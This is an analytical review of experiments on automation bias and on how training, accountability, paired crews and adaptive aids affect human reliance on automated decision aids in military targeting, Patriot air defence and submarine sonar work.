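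Explaining automation bias more fully has had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about the bias and the errors it causes. This reduced commission errors but not omission errors. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried similar training with professional aircrews in 2001, it had no detectable effect, and neither did prompts on the display to verify what the automation reported.

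Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the right kind of practice can greatly reduce one of the errors, at least for a while.

### Practising with an aid that fails

The percentages in the table are based on very few people. They imply that 8 of 10 students in the warning-only group overlooked the first unannounced fault, compared with 2 of 11 who had practised with missed faults. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 20 to 80 percentage points. The warning-only group should have had 12 members, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other two. Even if both had caught the fault, the difference would be statistically significant.

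Even 20 points would be much more than the 2 or 3 points a service might gain by selecting for attention, although that estimate was for commission errors.

The advantage had disappeared by the second unannounced fault, because the warning-only group had improved. These students seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as from two failures in practice. That is encouraging for training, but learning from a real failure is too dangerous for a targeting crew if the first one is an undetected missile launcher.

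Practice with faults the aid had missed made students check more when the aid reported no fault, but it didn't affect how thoroughly they checked its diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had earlier found that people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check more when the aid reported no fault.

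Both results make sense if people learn which parts of an aid to doubt. Practice with missed targets reduces reliance on the aid's silence, and practice with wrong alerts reduces compliance with its alerts. A gunner who has practised with software that overlooks vehicles may search areas the software has not marked more carefully, yet still accept a wrong "hostile" label.

Practice with only one kind of failure might even make the other kind more dangerous. In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with automation that either was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they took a three-hour test in which the automation both missed and misdiagnosed faults. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a misdiagnosis. They may have learned to trust whatever the system reported, because in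 training it had failed only by not reporting faults.

This is a good reason to include both wrong recommendations and missed targets in a course for targeting crews. Wrong recommendations probably deserve more of the course time, because they caused far more errors than missed faults did in the one-week experiment, but none of these experiments tested a course that combined the two.

### How long does the effect last, and what does it cost?

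Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the practice failures, so their results don't show whether the extra checking would last through a month of routine work. The one-week experiment comes closer to testing this. Its three kinds of training gave people different levels of trust in the automation, but those differences disappeared during the test. Although trust is only an indirect measure of behaviour, the result suggests that people soon replace what they learned in training with what they see the current system do.

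Operators trained to check an aid may lose the habit if the aid is usually right. Suppose software mislabels one vehicle in 200, and an operator sees 20 labels a day. After a course full of wrong labels, the operator may work for two weeks before seeing another, and will have had about 200 chances to learn that checking was unnecessary. Refresher sessions, or occasional test images with known wrong labels, might maintain the habit. A service would have to keep the test images out of any system that could lead to a real strike.

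Training can also make people distrust an aid too much. The students practised with an aid that missed 20% of faults. An operator who expects that rate from a much better system would waste time searching for missed faults. After practising with wrong labels, an operator might also reject correct ones. People who believe that one error means a system is broken seem especially likely to react this way. The experiments mainly counted errors of over-reliance, so they provide little evidence of how much algorithm aversion the practice caused.

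An instructor could limit this problem by telling operators how often the real aid fails and that the exercise contains many more failures. They would then practise recognizing bad recommendations without having to infer the aid's accuracy from the exercise.

### Teaching how the aid works

The best evidence on teaching people how an aid works is mixed and comes from a task similar to target recognition. In three experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain around an Army base. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

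Explanations therefore reduced algorithm aversion but risked increasing automation bias. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes errors seem understandable, and so less worrying, without helping anyone spot them. Teaching operators to recognize the conditions in which the aid fails might help more. For example, an operator who learns that the software looks for human shapes can understand why it might mark a bush, but one who learns that it often marks bushes at dusk knows when to look twice.

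Operators also need to know when the machine is better than they are. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch closely.

This is a good example of calibration through training because the rule covers one system in one situation. The Navy can test a catapult launch many times under similar conditions, and everyone can see whether the aircraft has cleared the deck. But an identification aid has to work against an enemy who changes camouflage and tactics, so a rule about when to trust it could be out of date within weeks.

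### Making operators answer for their accuracy

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Practice with one kind of failure has produced a narrower benefit. Accountability probably helps because people who expect to justify a decision look at more of the evidence, whatever the aid has reported.

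The result may not apply to professionals. In a 1998 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already know they are responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Targeting crews probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect.

However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. Few other findings link a characteristic of professional operators to errors caused by automation. This one is easy to overinterpret, because the comparison was post hoc and pilots who had just checked the automation carefully may have been more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

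What crews are held accountable for also matters. If a commander praises accuracy but ranks crews by how many targets they process in an hour, the crews have a strong reason to accept labels quickly. Punishing every wrong strike while ignoring missed targets could make crews too ready to reject recommendations, since rejecting a correct one would carry no penalty.

### Does a second person catch the errors?

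Adding a second operator would help a great deal if the two checked independently. If each missed 20% of an aid's mistakes, together they would miss only 4%. But if the second operator trusts the first one's answer, they would still miss 20%.

In the student experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. The 2001 study of professional aircrews also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

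The two crew members in these experiments had access to the same automation, so one of its errors could mislead both. Each may also have assumed that the other was checking. A targeting crew could avoid some of this by having one person identify the vehicle from the raw image before seeing the aid's label or the other person's answer. This would give that person a chance to disagree, but it would take longer, and these experiments don't show that it works.

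Independence also matters for selection. Pairing a trusting operator with a sceptical one adds little protection if the crew's procedure gives the sceptic only a finished recommendation to approve.

### Does training help the people most at risk?

None of these training experiments appears to report whether the effect of training varied with attentional control, working memory, trust propensity or any other proposed trait. Bahner and colleagues did not measure any of these traits. An average benefit could therefore come mainly from people who were already fairly careful, while the most susceptible operators improved very little.

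Training could plausibly help the most susceptible operators either more or less than others. Those who rarely check an aid have the most room to improve, but those who overlook its mistakes because their attention is poor under load may learn what to do and still fail to do it when radio traffic is heavy.

A trial could settle this, but it would need to be large. Suppose training reduces errors by three quarters of a standard deviation among people who score low on an attention test and by one quarter among those who score high, for an average of one half. A trial would need about 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 500 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between low and high scorers. The experiments described above had far fewer.

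Trainers may be able to identify the people at risk by how thoroughly they check an aid that is working correctly, without a personality or ability test. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who eventually caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was still working correctly. Students who accepted it had checked 49%. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, far higher than is plausible for a questionnaire or attention test.

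The correlation is probably an overestimate, because each student faced only one wrong diagnosis and only six students caught it. It also links behaviour early in a session to an error later in the same session with the same aid, which is much easier than predicting what someone will do in a different job a year later. But an instructor could still use the finding by logging each trainee's checks and giving more practice to those who seldom check.

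Extra checking would not help everyone. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that such people may discount evidence that contradicts the aid, or look at it without taking it in. They need practice interpreting the evidence, which a reminder to check does not provide.

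The two errors also seemed unrelated. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not make more omission errors than the others, or search less when the aid was silent. With 23 people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trainer should look for each habit separately rather than for a generally "biased" operator.

### Shallow training in Patriot crews

John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot air-defence system for the US Army Research Laboratory, has argued that the Army's training made its crews too dependent on automation. In his account, crews learned to work through routine console drills but had little practice in judging unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army tended to move people to other posts before they became experts. Operators had to supervise a highly automated system without knowing enough to overrule it sensibly.

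If Hawley is right, a short lesson on automation bias would not have solved the problem. An operator who doubts a classification still needs to know what else to check, what the radar picture should look like and how the system might have gone wrong. Learning this takes long practice with difficult cases. Without that knowledge, operators told to question the machine could reject correct classifications as well.

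Hawley's account draws on close experience of the system, but it is not a controlled comparison of differently trained crews. It is also more about an institution's habits than about differences between individuals. When a whole unit has had shallow training, even its most attentive members may lack the knowledge to catch an error.

In a civilian study of 210 people who diagnosed chronic wounds with an AI's advice, those with certified training in wound care agreed less often with its wrong recommendations, as did physicians and people who were better at diagnosis. The training was in wound care, not AI. People who seek a certificate may be more careful to begin with, so the study does not prove that the training protected them, but it suggests that an armed service should teach its analysts to recognize vehicles very well before it spends much time on how neural networks work.

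### Recent calls for AI instruction

Calls for better training have become more common as militaries have adopted AI, but most are less specific than the experiments. Kahn's call for rigorous training, the commitment in the Political Declaration and West Point's AI teaching all leave open how many wrong recommendations an operator should see in training and how often to repeat the exercise.

Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training with automation and equipment failures after AI enters the workplace. This fits the evidence that people learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them, provided the simulator includes the failures that matter in the job.

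Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, calls for clear procedures on using AI, mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate failures. The reports could be especially useful for training, because operators in the field often never learn whether the aid's label was right. A unit that checked a sample of labels afterward and shared the results with its crews would give them a chance to match their reliance to the aid's accuracy.

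The value of mandatory verification depends on what it requires operators to do. Naming the feature that identifies a vehicle would be harder to do without looking than just clicking, although operators under pressure could learn to give stock answers.

### Switching the aid on when an operator struggles

A service could instead change the aid to suit the operator. Adaptive automation makes these changes during the work, so it doesn't require testing operators' traits beforehand and can respond when a normally capable operator gets tired.

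Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested this idea with 16 young adults. In five-minute missions, each person identified targets from an unmanned aircraft, handled a ground robot's stops and answered radio messages. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved without warning, and participants had to press a key when they noticed.

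In some missions, participants did everything themselves. In others, aided target recognition took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

| | No aid | Aid for everyone | Adaptive aid |
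|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped people keep track of the map. Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adapting it to the individual produced a further gain. They give this gain as 54% in one place and 34% in another, and the table's percentages support the lower figure. Results on the situation questions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of aid.

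Adaptation probably did not cause the gain, because the aid stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions that participants completed. In the other 60, they got the same aid at the same time as in the missions where everyone received it. Even if leaving the aid off had raised detection from 0 to 100% in those four missions, it would have added only about 6 percentage points to the overall average, and the observed gain was 15. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps chance or an unnoticed difference between the missions.

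Parasuraman and colleagues also report that adaptive automation brought weaker performers up to the level of stronger ones. In the first set of missions with a lighter workload, three people did well enough that the aid stayed off, and the other 13, with the aid on, then performed about as well as they did. Some of this levelling could be regression to the mean, since the computer sorted people by only four icon movements. With only three people in one group, a real difference could also easily go undetected.

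The experiment did not test automation bias, because Parasuraman and colleagues do not report any errors by the aid. A rule like theirs could even increase commission errors, because it gives people automated identifications when they are too busy to notice changes on a map. They may also be too busy to notice a wrong label.

An older version of the idea looks more promising. In a flight simulation published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Halfway through, some had to take over the engine task for 10 minutes. They later detected more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. The benefit appeared both when everyone in a group had to take over and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did, so it is not clear that adapting to the individual was necessary. For targeting crews, the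 equivalent would be periods when operators identify vehicles without any labels.

### A sonar display that does the spatial work

Another approach is to change the aid's display so that the job no longer depends on an ability some operators lack. Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, with a plot that submarine crews use to locate other vessels. The plot shows a vessel's compass bearing on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. To point towards the vessel, an operator has to combine its bearing with the submarine's heading, which is hard when the submarine isn't facing north.

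In virtual reality, 81 novices pointed to where a ship was and where it had been 20 seconds earlier. After 40 trials with the ordinary plot, about half also got an overlay that wrapped the plot around their field of view, so that the ship's line appeared in the ship's actual direction. Everyone then did another 40 trials without the overlay.

On the harder trials, when the submarine's heading didn't line up with the plot, people with the overlay pointed about 20 degrees more accurately than people without it. They also answered 1.2 seconds faster on average. When the overlay disappeared, they pointed about 14 degrees less accurately than people who had never had it.

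Salamon and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it differs from automation bias. The overlay was always right, so using it heavily was sensible and following it could not cause an error. The experiment shows what may happen if such a display breaks down after people have learned to depend on it.

Part of the 14-degree difference may also come from which participants were excluded. Salamon and colleagues dropped anyone who did no better than chance during the second set of trials, which removed 13 of the 40 people without the overlay but only 3 of the 41 with it. The comparison group therefore lost many of its weakest members. The remaining groups already differed by about 9 degrees on the harder trials before the overlay appeared, apparently in favour of the people who never got it. Salamon and colleagues acknowledge a possible selection effect but doubt it explains the whole result,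 partly because the groups had similar scores on a mental-rotation test.

They also suggest that the overlay removed the need for spatial ability. Without the overlay, mental-rotation scores predicted accuracy on the harder trials across all 65 people in the analysis (a correlation of 0.32, p = 0.01). Among the 38 people who had the overlay, the correlation while they used it was 0.20, which was not significant (p = 0.23).

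A significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the correlations differ. With 38 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.49, which includes 0.32. A direct comparison that treats the groups as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.5. This is approximate, because the 38 people are also among the 65, but the data are clearly compatible with spatial ability mattering as much with the overlay as without it. Reliably detecting a difference between correlations of 0.32 and 0.20 would take more than 900 people in each of two separate groups.

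A better analysis would test directly whether the overlay reduced the accuracy gap between people with high and low spatial ability. It might well do so, since it performs the rotation for the user. If it does, a submarine service could accept people with weaker spatial skills for this task, as long as the display is dependable.

How people used the overlay may matter as much as their spatial ability. Salamon and colleagues tracked eye movements and divided the overlay group by how much they had looked towards the ordinary plot while the overlay was available. Those who looked more did about as well afterwards as people who had never had the overlay, while those who looked less did much worse.

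Nobody assigned participants to look at the plot, so the better learners may have been more motivated. But an instructor can teach trainees where to look. Researchers could tell half of the trainees to read the ordinary plot before using the overlay, and then make the overlay wrong on some trials. Comparing the two halves would show whether the instruction protects people from a faulty display as well as from a missing one, and recording everyone's spatial ability would show who benefits.
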